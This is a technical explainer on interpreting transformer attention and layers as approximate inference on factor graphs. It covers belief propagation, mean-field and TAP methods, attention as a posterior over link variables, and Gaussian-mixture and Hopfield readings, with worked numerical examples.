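# Transformer layers as approximate inference on factor graphs

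## What is marginalisation on a factor graph, and what does a transformer layer compute?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and revises those vectors layer by layer. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A factor graph, which comes from statistics and coding theory, is a diagram of how a probability distribution over many variables splits into a product of functions that each involve only a few of the variables. Statisticians use these graphs for inference, which means working out how probable each value of an unknown variable is, given what they know about the others.

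Transformer layers and the standard inference algorithms for factor graphs use similar arithmetic. In a transformer layer, each position adds weighted contributions from other positions to its own vector. In the inference algorithms, each variable combines contributions from its neighbours with its own evidence. Several researchers have argued from this similarity that a transformer layer carries out a step of approximate inference on some factor graph. How far this is true depends on which graph and algorithm are meant and in what way the inference is approximate, and explaining these details requires a few definitions.

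### Factor graphs, potentials and marginals

Take $N$ variables $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each with finitely many possible values. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, consider joint distributions of the form

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_a f_a(x_a).$$

Each $f_a$ is a non-negative function, called a potential, of a subset $x_a$ of the variables. The constant $Z$, the partition function, is the sum of the product of the potentials over all joint states, so that the probabilities add up to one. The factor graph has one node per variable, one node per factor, and an edge wherever a variable is an argument of a factor. A unary potential involves one variable and typically represents local evidence about it. A pairwise potential involves two variables and measures how compatible their values are.

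Unlike a probability distribution, a potential need not sum to one. Multiplying it by a constant leaves the distribution unchanged, because $Z$ is multiplied by the same constant. Its logarithm, the log-potential, is often easier to work with because products become sums. For a variable with two values, a related scale is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, on which independent pieces of evidence add.

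The marginal of a variable is its distribution after all the others have dropped out of the account by summation:

$$p_i(x_i)=\sum_{x\setminus x_i}p(x).$$

Marginalisation means computing that sum. When some variables are observed, we find the posterior marginal of a hidden variable by fixing the observed variables at their values, summing over the other hidden variables and renormalising. In many applications the potentials depend on the observed input, and the graph then covers only the hidden variables. Such a model is called a conditional random field (CRF), and some derivations of attention start from one.

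### Conditional independence and the Markov blanket

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third set of variables if, for anyone who already knows the values in that set, learning one of the two says nothing more about the other. A factor graph makes claims of this kind through its missing edges. Yedidia and colleagues use a small example with four variables,

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=\frac1Z f_A(x_1,x_2)\,f_B(x_2,x_3,x_4)\,f_C(x_4).$$

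Every path from $x_1$ to $x_3$ or $x_4$ runs through $x_2$. When $x_2$ is fixed, the product splits into one part containing $x_1$ and another containing $x_3$ and $x_4$, so $x_1$ is independent of both given $x_2$. More generally, two variables in an undirected graph are conditionally independent if every path between them passes through an observed variable.

The Markov blanket of a variable is the set of variables that separates it from the rest of the graph. Frey (2012) points out in *Extending Factor Graphs so as to Unify Directed and Undirected Graphical Models* that the blanket consists of the variable's second neighbours, which are the other variables that share a factor with it. In the example, the blanket of $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the blanket of $x_2$ is the other three variables. Blankets are informative only when the graph is sparse, a limitation that *Introduction to Graphical Modelling*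 (2010) notes for both directed and undirected models. If every variable shares a factor with every other, each blanket contains all the other variables and the graph implies no independence.

A missing connection implies an independence, but connected variables may still be independent, since the potential on their connection might be constant.

Frey describes a pattern that closely resembles one in attention. A variable $z$ has two possible parents, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and a switch $m$ determines which of them $z$ depends on. If nothing is observed, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are independent. If only $z$ is observed, they become dependent, because whatever $c_0$ fails to explain about $z$ may be explained by $c_1$. If $m$ is observed too, they are independent again, because $z$ then gives information about only one of them. Frey shows that neither of the two older kinds of graphical model, Bayesian networks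 (with directed edges) and Markov random fields (with undirected edges), can represent all of these facts at once, while a factor graph with some directed edges can. In work on transformers, the switch corresponds to a selection variable, which is a hidden variable that records which position a token is linked to.

### Why exact marginals are costly

The naive way to compute one marginal is to sum over every joint state, and three hundred two-valued variables have $2^{300}$ of them, about $10^{90}$. Factorisation can greatly reduce this work. On a chain, where each variable shares factors only with the variables before and after it, one can sum out the variable at the end, store the result as a small table over its neighbour, and repeat. Each step handles a table of four entries, so three hundred variables take on the order of a thousand multiplications.

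Loops make this harder. Summing out a variable creates a new function of all its neighbours, and if those neighbours were not already in a common factor, the new table is larger than the old ones. The graph's treewidth determines how large the tables must get under the best elimination order. A tree has treewidth 1, while a graph in which every pair of the $n$ variables is linked has treewidth $n-1$. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) therefore advises checking the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer, since a large number of variables does not by itself rule one out.

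*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) reviews known results on how hard inference is and adds a new one. Inference takes linear time on trees. The junction-tree method handles loops by grouping variables into clusters that form a tree, but it takes time exponential in the treewidth. In general, both exact and approximate inference are NP-hard. The paper proves that, for two-valued variables, no family of graphs with growing treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. The proof assumes a standard conjecture of complexity theory and a hypothesis about graph minors that was still open when the paper was written.

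These results concern algorithms that must work for any potentials on the given graph. Exact inference on a dense graph can be easy for particular potentials, so a link between every pair of tokens does not by itself rule out exact inference by a transformer. For arbitrary potentials on such a graph, though, a fixed number of layers that each take little compute could only do approximate inference.

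### Belief propagation

Belief propagation organises the chain calculation so that it yields every marginal at once, on any tree. Messages travel along the edges, each of them a table over the values of one variable. In the notation of Yedidia and colleagues, slightly altered, a variable $i$ sends to a neighbouring factor $a$

$$\nu_{i\to a}(x_i)=\prod_{c\in N(i)\setminus a}\mu_{c\to i}(x_i),$$

and a factor $a$ sends to a neighbouring variable $i$

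$$\mu_{a\to i}(x_i)=\sum_{x_a\setminus x_i}f_a(x_a)\prod_{j\in N(a)\setminus i}\nu_{j\to a}(x_j).$$

Here $N(\cdot)$ is the set of neighbours. The estimated marginal, or belief, is the normalised product of the incoming messages: $b_i(x_i)\propto\prod_{a\in N(i)}\mu_{a\to i}(x_i)$. The algorithm is also called sum-product because it alternates between sums and products.

The important symbols are the set-minus signs, which exclude from each message to a node whatever that node has sent. This recipient exclusion, which physicists call the cavity rule, prevents a variable's own message from being sent back to it and counted as new evidence. When every factor has at most two arguments, the two kinds of message merge into one per directed edge, and *Stochastic Belief Propagation* (2011) presents the algorithm in this form. A link between two variables then carries a different message in each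 direction, and neither message is a function of the sender's belief alone.

On a tree, the messages stop changing after finitely many rounds, and the beliefs are then the exact marginals. In the four-variable example above, expanding the messages into $x_1$ by substitution gives $\sum_{x_2,x_3,x_4}f_Af_Bf_C$, which is the marginal by definition.

The same updates can be run on a graph with loops. The results are often good, but there is no guarantee, and sometimes the messages never settle. Yedidia and colleagues give a small example of an error. Three two-valued variables form a triangle. The factors between 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3 favour agreement, giving weight 0.4 to each state in which the values agree and 0.1 to each in which they differ. The factor between 2 and 3 has these weights reversed, so it favours difference. Belief propagation settles on even odds for each variable, which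 is correct. For the pairs it returns the factors themselves, so each of the three preferences holds with probability 0.8. No joint distribution has those pair probabilities, because the three preferences cannot all hold at once. At least one fails in every joint state, so their failure probabilities must add up to at least 1, but here they add up to only 0.6. Summing over the eight states shows that each preference actually holds with probability of about 0.65. The loop makes belief propagation overstate how strongly the variables are related. The single marginals are still correct here, but in other graphs they can be wrong too.

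The max-product algorithm replaces each sum in sum-product with a maximum, to find the single most probable joint state. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states that, like sum-product, it finishes in finite time on graphs without cycles. The two algorithms can give different most probable values for the same variable. Suppose two variables take the values (1, 1) with probability 0.4, and the values (0, 1) and (0, 0) with probability 0.3 each. The first variable is 1 in the most probable joint state, but its marginal probability of being 0 is 0.6.

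### Mean-field inference

Mean-field inference gives up on dependence between the variables from the start. It looks for the product distribution $b(x)=\prod_i b_i(x_i)$ closest to the true one, where "closest" has a particular meaning. For any trial distribution $b$, define the free energy

$$F(b)=-\sum_x b(x)\sum_a\ln f_a(x_a)+\sum_x b(x)\ln b(x).$$

The first term is low when $b$ puts high probability on states with high potentials. The second is low when $b$ spreads its probability widely. Rearranging gives $F(b)=-\ln Z+D(b\,\|\,p)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $b=p$. Minimising $F$ over all distributions would therefore recover $p$ exactly, but this is intractable, so mean-field inference minimises $F$ only over product distributions.

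It does so one variable at a time. Hold every $b_j$ fixed except $b_i$. As a function of $b_i$, the free energy is then, up to a constant, the divergence of $b_i$ from a normalised exponential, so the best choice is that exponential itself:

$$b_i(x_i)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{a\in N(i)}\ \sum_{x_a\setminus x_i}\ln f_a(x_a)\prod_{j\in N(a)\setminus i}b_j(x_j)\Big).$$

The update for a variable averages each neighbouring log-potential over the current beliefs about the other variables, adds up the averages, exponentiates and normalises. The last two operations together are a softmax, which a transformer uses to compute attention weights. If variables are updated one at a time, no update can raise $F$, though the procedure may settle in a local minimum. If all variables are updated simultaneously from old values, this guarantee no longer holds, and the beliefs can oscillate forever.

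Mean-field inference is exact only if the variables are independent under $p$, but it can still work well when each variable has many neighbours and none of them matters much on its own. Each node's update uses its neighbours' full current beliefs, including what the node itself contributed to them, which belief propagation leaves out. Yedidia and colleagues relate the two algorithms by proving that the fixed points of belief propagation are the stationary points of a different free energy, the Bethe free energy, which uses joint beliefs about the arguments of each factor as well as beliefs about single variables. The Bethe free energy is exact on a tree. On a graph with loops, it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on $-\ln Z$, whereas the mean-field free energy always is.

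### A two-variable example

The smallest case in which the two algorithms differ has two variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. A unary log-potential is $\theta_i s_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the field on the variable, and a pairwise log-potential is $J_{ij}s_is_j$, where $J_{ij}$ is the coupling. The mean $m_i$ determines the marginal, since the probability of $+1$ is $(1+m_i)/2$. An isolated variable has mean $\tanh\theta_i$ and log-odds $2\theta_i$.

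Let the field on $s_1$ be 0.5, let there be none on $s_2$, and let the coupling be 0.5:

$$p(s_1,s_2)\propto\exp(0.5\,s_1+0.5\,s_1s_2).$$

There is direct evidence about $s_1$ only, and $s_2$ tends to agree with it. The four states have weights $e=2.718$ for $(+,+)$, 1 for $(+,-)$, $e^{-1}=0.368$ for $(-,+)$ and 1 for $(-,-)$, with sum 5.086. The exact means follow by addition and subtraction:

$$m_1=\frac{2.718+1-0.368-1}{5.086}=0.462,\qquad m_2=\frac{2.718-1+0.368-1}{5.086}=0.214.$$

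For belief propagation each message shrinks to one number, an effective field. In the form that *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009) gives, with the notation changed,

$$u_{i\to j}=\tanh^{-1}\!\Big(\tanh J_{ij}\,\tanh\big(\theta_i+\!\!\sum_{k\in N(i)\setminus j}\!\!u_{k\to i}\big)\Big),\qquad m_i=\tanh\Big(\theta_i+\sum_{k\in N(i)}u_{k\to i}\Big).$$

The message from $s_1$ to $s_2$ is $\tanh^{-1}(0.462\times0.462)=0.217$. The message from $s_2$ to $s_1$ is zero because $s_2$ has no field of its own and the rule excludes the message it received from $s_1$. So $m_1=\tanh 0.5=0.462$ and $m_2=\tanh 0.217=0.214$. Both values are exact, as they must be on a graph with a single link.

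The mean-field update for such variables reduces to $m_i=\tanh(\theta_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j)$, here

$$m_1=\tanh(0.5+0.5\,m_2),\qquad m_2=\tanh(0.5\,m_1).$$

Starting from $m_2=0$ and updating in turn gives the pairs $(m_1,m_2)$ = (0.462, 0.227), (0.547, 0.267), (0.560, 0.273), which settle at about (0.563, 0.274). The first value of $m_1$ is exactly right, and every later update makes it worse. The evidence about $s_1$ raises $m_2$, and $m_2$ then enters the update for $s_1$ as though it were evidence from elsewhere, although all of it came from $s_1$. This echo raises the log-odds for $s_1=+1$ from 1.0, the value of the direct evidence, to 1.27. It also causes most of the excess in $m_2$. The small remainder arises because mean field sends $Jm_1=0.231$ on the first pass, where the correct message is 0.217.

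Mean field is working correctly, but minimising the divergence from the true joint distribution does not necessarily give the correct marginals. Its answer has a divergence of 0.088, lower than the 0.094 for the product of the two exact marginals.

Physicists have long had a partial remedy in the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations, which subtract from the field on each variable an estimate of its own echo. *Expectation Propagation* (2014) gives them as

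$$m_i=\tanh\Big(\theta_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-m_i\sum_jJ_{ij}^2(1-m_j^2)\Big).$$

The new term is the Onsager reaction term. *Dynamic mean-field and cavity methods for diluted Ising systems* (2011) explains that $J_{ij}m_i$ is the field that variable $i$ exerts on its neighbour $j$, and $1-m_j^2$ measures how readily $j$ responds. In the example, at the mean-field solution, the field returning from $s_2$ to $s_1$ is 0.137 and the reaction term is 0.130, so the term accounts for nearly all of the echo. Solving the TAP equations gives 0.450 and 0.186, which slightly over-corrects.

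| Method | Mean of $s_1$ | Mean of $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 0.462 | 0.214 |
| Belief propagation | 0.462 | 0.214 |
| Mean field | 0.563 | 0.274 |
| TAP | 0.450 | 0.186 |

The correction works better for systems with very many weak couplings than for a single strong one. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), mean field keeps only the first order of an expansion in the couplings, while TAP also keeps the second. In a standard model where every variable interacts weakly and randomly with every other, the higher orders vanish as the system grows. According to *Cavity Method* (2014), TAP is valid for this model only at high temperature, where the couplings are in effect not too strong.

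The echo in plain mean field is also worst when couplings are strong. If we remove the field from the example and raise the coupling to 1.5, both exact means are zero by symmetry. But the mean-field free energy has its minima where both means are $+0.859$ or both are $-0.859$, and only the variables' influence on each other sustains these values.

### What one transformer layer computes

Let $h_i$ be the vector at position $i$. A layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which uses vectors at other positions, and then the output of a feed-forward block, which uses only the vector at position $i$. The residual stream is the running vector to which all the blocks add their outputs.

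The equations below are for the pre-norm form common in current language models, in which each block normalises its input before reading it. The normalisation, layer norm, subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Write $z_i=\mathrm{LN}(h_i)$. An attention head $r$ has three learned matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value at each position:

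$$q_i^r=W_Q^r z_i,\qquad k_j^r=W_K^r z_j,\qquad v_j^r=W_V^r z_j.$$

The head scores every position $j$ against position $i$ by the dot product of query and key, divides by the square root of their common dimension $d_r$ to keep the scores in a moderate range, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. It then averages the values with those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}^r=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i^r\cdot k_j^r/\sqrt{d_r}\big)}{\sum_{l\in A(i)}\exp\!\big(q_i^r\cdot k_l^r/\sqrt{d_r}\big)},\qquad o_i^r=\sum_{j\in A(i)}\alpha_{ij}^r v_j^r.$$

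$A(i)$ is the set of positions that position $i$ may attend to. The weights are positive and sum to one over $A(i)$, so they have the form of a probability distribution over positions, whether or not they are the probabilities of anything. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and an output matrix, here cut into one slice $W_O^r$ per head, maps their results back to the size of the residual stream, where the layer adds them:

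$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_r W_O^r o_i^r.$$

The feed-forward block then normalises again, multiplies by a matrix that expands the vector (often to about four times its length), applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry, contracts the result to the original size and adds it:

$$h_i^{\text{new}}=h_i'+W_2\,\phi\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(h_i')\big).$$

This description omits biases, and models differ in details such as the choice of $\phi$. Attention as written ignores word order, so a transformer also needs position information, either in the initial vectors or in the scores. After the last layer, a language model normalises $h_i$ once more, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and applies a softmax to get probabilities for a token.

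The older post-norm arrangement normalises the sum of the stream and the block's output, so each layer rescales everything that came before. Pre-norm instead leaves the stream, after any number of layers, as the initial vector plus a sum of block outputs. This additive form would suit a probabilistic reading in which the terms are contributions to a log-potential.

Encoders and decoders differ in $A(i)$. In an encoder, such as BERT, $A(i)$ contains every position. In a decoder, such as the GPT models, it contains only positions up to and including $i$. A causal mask sets all other scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. This keeps the vector at position $i$ from depending on later tokens, which the model is trained to predict. Belief propagation sends messages in both directions along every link, so a causally masked layer passes at most half of those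 messages.

### What a mapping has to specify

A transformer can easily be shown to pass messages, which is necessary for the claim that it performs inference but far from sufficient. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, Chaitanya Joshi's 2020 post in The Gradient, treats a sentence as a graph in which every word is a neighbour of every other, and attention as the rule by which each word aggregates its neighbours' features. *Inferring Inference* (Raju, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a general scheme with a message function of two nodes' states and their coupling, a rule for aggregating incoming messages, and a rule for updating a node. Mean-field inference and belief propagation are special cases of this scheme. Attention also fits if the aggregation keeps two running sums, one for the numerator of the softmax and one for its denominator. But so does PageRank, the algorithm for ranking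 web pages by their links, and its output is an importance score for each page, not a posterior belief about a hidden variable.

A substantive proposal has to specify the variables, the potentials and the inference algorithm the layer runs. The variables might be token identities, hidden labels attached to tokens, selection variables, or binary features somewhere inside the vectors, and the same layer looks like a different calculation under each choice. For the potentials, the proposal has to specify which ones the trained weights fix and which depend on the input. Without defined potentials, there is no joint distribution, and so no exact marginal to compare an approximate one with. The algorithm matters because the same graph with the same potentials gives 0.462 under one algorithm and 0.563 under another.

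A single output could come from a biased algorithm on one graph or an exact algorithm on another. The mean-field values 0.563 and 0.274, for example, are also the exact means of two uncoupled variables with fields of 0.637 and 0.281. To tell the two cases apart, we have to vary the evidence and see how the outputs change, and even that may not be enough. Raju and colleagues built an artificial network of 500 units that carried out TAP inference on ten hidden variables, then tried to recover the couplings and the message function from its activity. Their first fit reproduced the activity very well but had the wrong couplings and the wrong message function. They came close to the true ones only after adding a preference for message functions with few terms.

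## What does a single attention head sum over?

An attention head's weights have the form of a probability distribution over positions, so the natural candidate for a hidden variable is a position. On this reading, each token is linked to exactly one unknown position, and the head averages over the possible positions. The idea is slightly older than the transformer. Kim, Denton and colleagues, in *Structured Attention Networks* (2017), described attention as an expectation over one hidden categorical variable, with recurrent translation networks in mind. Later work on transformers tends to start from Singh and Buckley's version in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* (NeurIPS 2023), where the hidden variable is an edge in a graphical model, so that there is a joint distribution to do inference on.

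### From potentials to attention weights

Let the selection variable $S_i$ be the position to which token $i$ has its link. Its possible values are the positions in $A(i)$, and its prior gives each of them the same probability. A link from $i$ to $j$ has the log-potential $\psi_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, which is high when query and key match. With $x$ for the token vectors, the joint distribution is

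$$p(x,S)=\frac1Z\prod_i p(S_i)\,\exp(\psi_{i,S_i}).$$

Potentials on single tokens could stand in this product too, but they would cancel in the next step. Once the tokens are known, the product splits into one factor per selection, and we can normalise each factor separately:

$$p(S_i=j\mid x)=\frac{p(S_i=j)\exp(\psi_{ij})}{\sum_{l\in A(i)}p(S_i=l)\exp(\psi_{il})}=\alpha_{ij}.$$

The uniform prior cancels, leaving the softmax row of standard attention. With $m$ queries and $n$ keys there are $n^m$ joint selections, but because the sum splits by query, the head computes only $m$ separate sums of $n$ terms each.

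If the link leads to $j$, the model predicts the value $v_j=W_Vx_j$. Since the link is unknown, the best available prediction is the posterior expectation $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$, which is the head's output.

Suppose token 3 has the query $(1,0)$, with the factor $1/\sqrt d$ already absorbed, and the three keys are $(2,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the posterior probabilities of the three links are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are the numbers 4, 1 and −2, the output is $0.665\times4+0.245\times1-0.090\times2=2.73$.

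### What is exact and what is assumed

The softmax row equals the posterior exactly, by an algebraic identity. The identity holds for any softmax over any scores, once we define the scores as log joint probabilities. Singh and Buckley's own list of cases includes the final classification layer of a neural network, with classes in place of keys. The identity therefore gives no evidence that a trained head infers anything. For the head to be doing inference, its scores would have to behave like evidence about links that matter in the data.

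The model treats the token vectors as observed, which is reasonable in the first layer. In later layers, these vectors are outputs of earlier heads and, on this reading, contain averages over earlier unknown links. The head's calculation still treats them as known exactly. A fuller model would treat both the token labels and the selections as hidden.

The term $p(S_i)$ is a factor in the model and only approximately a prior. Strictly, a prior is the distribution of the selections before the tokens are seen, which we would get by summing the joint distribution over all possible tokens. That sum can differ from one graph to another. If the tokens are Gaussian, for example, it differs slightly between graphs in which two queries share a key and graphs in which they do not. This does not affect the posterior given the tokens.

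The graph does not determine the value function. The potentials fix the probability of each link, but $W_V$ is a separate learned matrix, and any other function of the graph would fit the derivation equally well. Singh and Buckley use this freedom to design a two-hop variant, whose value includes the neighbour's neighbour. If $P$ is the attention matrix, the output changes from $PVX$ to $(P+P^2)VX$ with no new parameters. They tested it on ten-token sequences in which the target depends on two of the others. One layer of ordinary self-attention could not learn the task, while one two-hop layer performed almost as well as two ordinary layers.

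There is a further limit on exactness, which Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) pointed out for earlier networks in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*. True marginalisation runs the rest of the network once for every possible link and averages the results, whereas attention averages the values first and runs the rest of the network once on that average. The two agree if everything downstream is linear, or if the link is certain. Suppose that the values 4, 1 and −2 above are log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The three links then imply probabilities of 0.982, 0.731 and 0.119, whose posterior average is 0.843. Averaging the log-odds first gives 2.73, which corresponds to a probability of 0.939. In a pre-norm transformer, the output matrix and the addition to the residual stream are linear, so the expectation remains exact until the next normalisation.

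Deng and colleagues proved that the error in any output probability is at most the maximum curvature of the downstream function, and they measured the error's practical effect on German–English translation with a recurrent network. Ordinary attention reached a perplexity of 7.17 (lower is better), while training on the exact marginal likelihood, with the same architecture and number of parameters, reached 6.34. Hard attention, which samples one link and follows it, did slightly worse than ordinary attention, at 7.38.

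These results are hard to reconcile with the first version of Singh and Buckley's *Attention* (2023), which presented ordinary attention as exact marginalisation and argued that hard attention must always do worse because it is a random approximation to it. The published version drops that argument. The narrower claim that the head computes exactly the expected value vector under its own posterior still holds.

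### Masks and position biases as priors

If the prior is not uniform it no longer cancels, and its logarithm adds to the score:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\psi_{ij}+\ln p(S_i=j)\big).$$

A mask gives some positions a prior of zero and the rest a uniform prior. The best-known example is the causal mask, but sparse attention, which lets each token attend to a fixed pattern of positions, works the same way. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) extends this to ALiBi, which subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance. Exponentiating this linear penalty gives a Laplace distribution, so an ALiBi head's prior favours recent tokens.

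The effect can be strong. In the three-key example, a sliding window of two positions removes key 1, and the prior from an ALiBi penalty of 1 per position happens to cancel the evidence from the scores completely.

| Prior on the three links | Posterior | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.73 |
| Window of two positions | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 0.19 |
| ALiBi, penalty 1 per position | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 |

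Bianchessi and colleagues replace ALiBi's linear penalty with $-|(j-i-\mu)/\alpha|^\beta$, which gives a generalised Gaussian prior with adjustable $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the prior has a heavier tail than ALiBi's, so distant tokens keep more weight. They also allow negative $\beta$, which suppresses nearby tokens, and some heads had negative $\beta$ in the model that retrieved a hidden passkey from the longest contexts. The generalised Gaussian is not defined for negative $\beta$, but the exponentiated biases still normalise to a proper prior over positions when the context is finite.

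Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, arrive at the same formula by optimisation. Among all distributions $w$ over positions, with $\pi$ for the prior, $s_j$ for the unscaled scores and $\tau$ for a temperature, the attention weights minimise

$$-\sum_j w_js_j+\tau\,D(w\,\|\,\pi).$$

At $\tau=1$ this is, up to a constant, the free energy that mean-field inference minimises. Mean field ignores dependence between variables, but here there is only one variable, so the minimum is the exact posterior. Litman and Guo use the formula to explain attention sinks, which are positions (often the first token) that receive a large share of the weight regardless of the query. When the scores contain little information, the posterior stays close to the prior, so a peaked prior gives the head a default position. In their account, an ordinary transformer has no separate place to store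 this default, so it must learn unusually long key vectors for the sink token.

The division between prior and potential is loose. Only the sum $\psi_{ij}+\ln p(S_i=j)$ affects the output, so a term that depends on the key alone can count as either. In Singh and Buckley's scheme, absolute position encodings, which add a position vector to each token before the head processes it, change the potentials, while relative encodings change the prior. Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, cannot be divided this way. As Litman and Guo point out, the size of their positional effect scales with the lengths of the query and key, so no fixed prior reproduces it.

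Singh and Buckley also tried a prior of unknown width. They gave the link a geometric distribution over distance and put a beta distribution on the geometric distribution's parameter. A few rounds of mean-field updates then widen or narrow the window to suit the input. On toy sequences of fifty tokens, this saved computation when the relevant token was usually close or the vectors were long.

### Several heads and structured selections

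A layer with several heads needs one selection variable per head for each token, each with its own potentials and values. The layer adds up the heads' outputs. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the selections are independent, so we can't tell from the layer's output whether they are. Singh and Buckley limit their claim to a single head and leave multiple heads and layers to future work.

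Kim and colleagues had gone further in one respect, by linking selections to each other explicitly. They replace the single categorical variable with a CRF over many hidden variables, compute its marginals by message passing inside the network, and use those marginals as attention weights. In one model, each source position has a two-valued variable for whether the network selects it, and neighbouring variables are linked in a chain, so the network can select a run of adjacent characters. In another model, the selections must form a dependency tree, in which each word has one parent and the links do not cross. Computing exact marginals takes time linear in sentence length for the chain and cubic for the tree.

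The benefit depended on how much structure the task had. Kim and colleagues trained networks to rewrite arithmetic formulas from prefix to infix notation and measured how much of the output was correct before the first mistake. With brackets nested four deep, this was 23.3% for independent selections and 64.5% for tree-structured ones. In translation from unsegmented Japanese characters to English, the chain raised the BLEU score (higher is better) from 12.6 to 14.6, but it added only 0.2 when the input was already divided into words. On question answering over lists of facts, a chain over successive selections identified the right sequence of facts in 53.7% of cases, compared with 39.6% for a standard network, but the two answered about the same number of questions correctly. Evidently, a network can answer correctly even when its posterior over links is wrong or vague.

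Kim and colleagues also tested independent binary selections without the chain. Each weight is then a sigmoid of its own score, the weights need not sum to one, and a token can have several links or none. Softmax attention assumes that $S_i$ has exactly one value, so each token has exactly one link.

### The Gaussian-mixture reading

*Probabilistic Transformers* (Movellan and Gabbur, 2020) starts from a different generative model, in which each position $j$ is a component of a mixture that produces pairs of queries and values. The query comes from a Gaussian centred on the key $k_j$ and the value from a Gaussian centred on $v_j$, with precisions (inverse variances) $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To find the most probable value for a given query, the paper uses expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing each component's probability under the current guess and moving the guess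 to the best value under those probabilities.

Standard attention is a special case, under several constraints. First, all components must have the same precisions. With prior $\pi_j$ and current guess $v$, the weight of component $j$ is then

$$w_j\propto\pi_j\exp\big(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|q-k_j\|^2-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|v-v_j\|^2\big).$$

Expanding the first square gives the dot product $\alpha\,q\cdot k_j$ that attention uses, but also a term $-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|k_j\|^2$ that attention lacks. The second square gives a similar extra term in $\|v_j\|^2$. To cancel both terms, Movellan and Gabbur set the prior proportional to $\exp(\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|k_j\|^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|v_j\|^2)$. They then let $\beta$ go to zero, so that the value distributions become infinitely broad and the weights no longer depend on the current guess. One EM step then gives the standard attention output.

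The condition on the prior is substantial. With $\alpha=1$ and equal priors, the weights in the running example would be 0.307, 0.507 and 0.186. The highest goes to key 2, which is closest to the query, whereas attention gives most weight to key 1, which is farther away but longer. To recover the attention weights, the three components need prior probabilities of 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154, which means that a longer key gets a higher prior simply because it is longer.

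The conditions on the values are less fundamental, because they come from looking for the most probable value. The mixture's mean value given the query is $\sum_jp(j\mid q)\,v_j$ at any $\beta$, the same expectation as in Singh and Buckley's model. The condition on key length still applies unless all keys are equally long.

Singh and Buckley regard Gaussian mixtures as a special case of their framework. They think mixtures are enough for cross-attention, where queries and keys come from different sequences, but not for self-attention, where every token is both a query and a key.

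Two recent papers use mixtures in other ways. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) assumes that the context vectors themselves come from a few Gaussian clusters. Under that assumption, softmax attention amounts to attention within each cluster, with weights on the clusters that depend on the query. Linear attention, a variant that omits the softmax to reduce computation, combines the clusters in fixed proportions. *Gaussian Mixture Attention* (2026) places a small number $K$ of hidden components between queries and keys, so computation for $N$ tokens grows with $NK$ rather than $N^2$ as in standard attention.

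### Summing the selection out of a free energy

So far the vectors were known and only the link was hidden. Suppose now that the vector at one end of the link, $y$, is unknown too, while the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ at the possible other ends are observed. Collapsed variational inference sums out the selection first and then estimates $y$ alone. Singh and Buckley approximate the posterior of $y$ by a Gaussian with mean $\hat y$ and keep only the leading term of the free energy, $F(\hat y)\approx-\ln\sum_j\exp f_j(\hat y)$, where $f_j$ is the log joint probability if the link leads to $j$. Differentiating gives

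$$-\nabla F=\sum_j\mathrm{softmax}_j(f)\,\nabla f_j.$$

This has the form of attention, with the gradient $\nabla f_j$ as the value. The model determines the value function, which is unconstrained in a transformer head.

With a log-potential $-\tfrac12\|y\|^2$ on the unknown vector and $y\cdot x_j$ on the link, the free energy and its stationary points are, up to a constant,

$$F(\hat y)=\tfrac12\|\hat y\|^2-\ln\sum_j\exp(\hat y\cdot x_j),\qquad \hat y=\sum_j\mathrm{softmax}_j(\hat y\cdot x_j)\,x_j.$$

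Replacing $\hat y$ with the right-hand side never raises $F$. The logarithmic term, with its minus sign, is concave, so it lies below its tangent at the current $\hat y$. Replacing the term with this tangent gives an upper bound on $F$ that equals $F$ at the current $\hat y$, and the update exactly minimizes this bound.

The modern continuous Hopfield network, an associative memory that starts from a cue and retrieves a similar stored vector, uses the same update. If we store the three keys of the example and start from the query $(1,0)$, the first update gives $(1.575,0.090)$, the second gives $(1.760,0.037)$, and the sequence settles at about $(1.818,0.023)$, with a weight of 0.841 on key 1. A transformer head applies the update only once, and it returns a weighted average of separate value vectors rather than of the stored keys.

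The iteration converges to a peak of the density of $y$, not to its posterior mean. In this model $y$ has a mixture distribution with a Gaussian at each stored vector and the same length-dependent weights as before, 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154, so its mean is $(1.537,0.154)$. The cue is only the starting point and does not count as evidence. Singh and Buckley concede that their approximation to the free energy is crude and arguably destroys the favourable properties of Bayesian methods.

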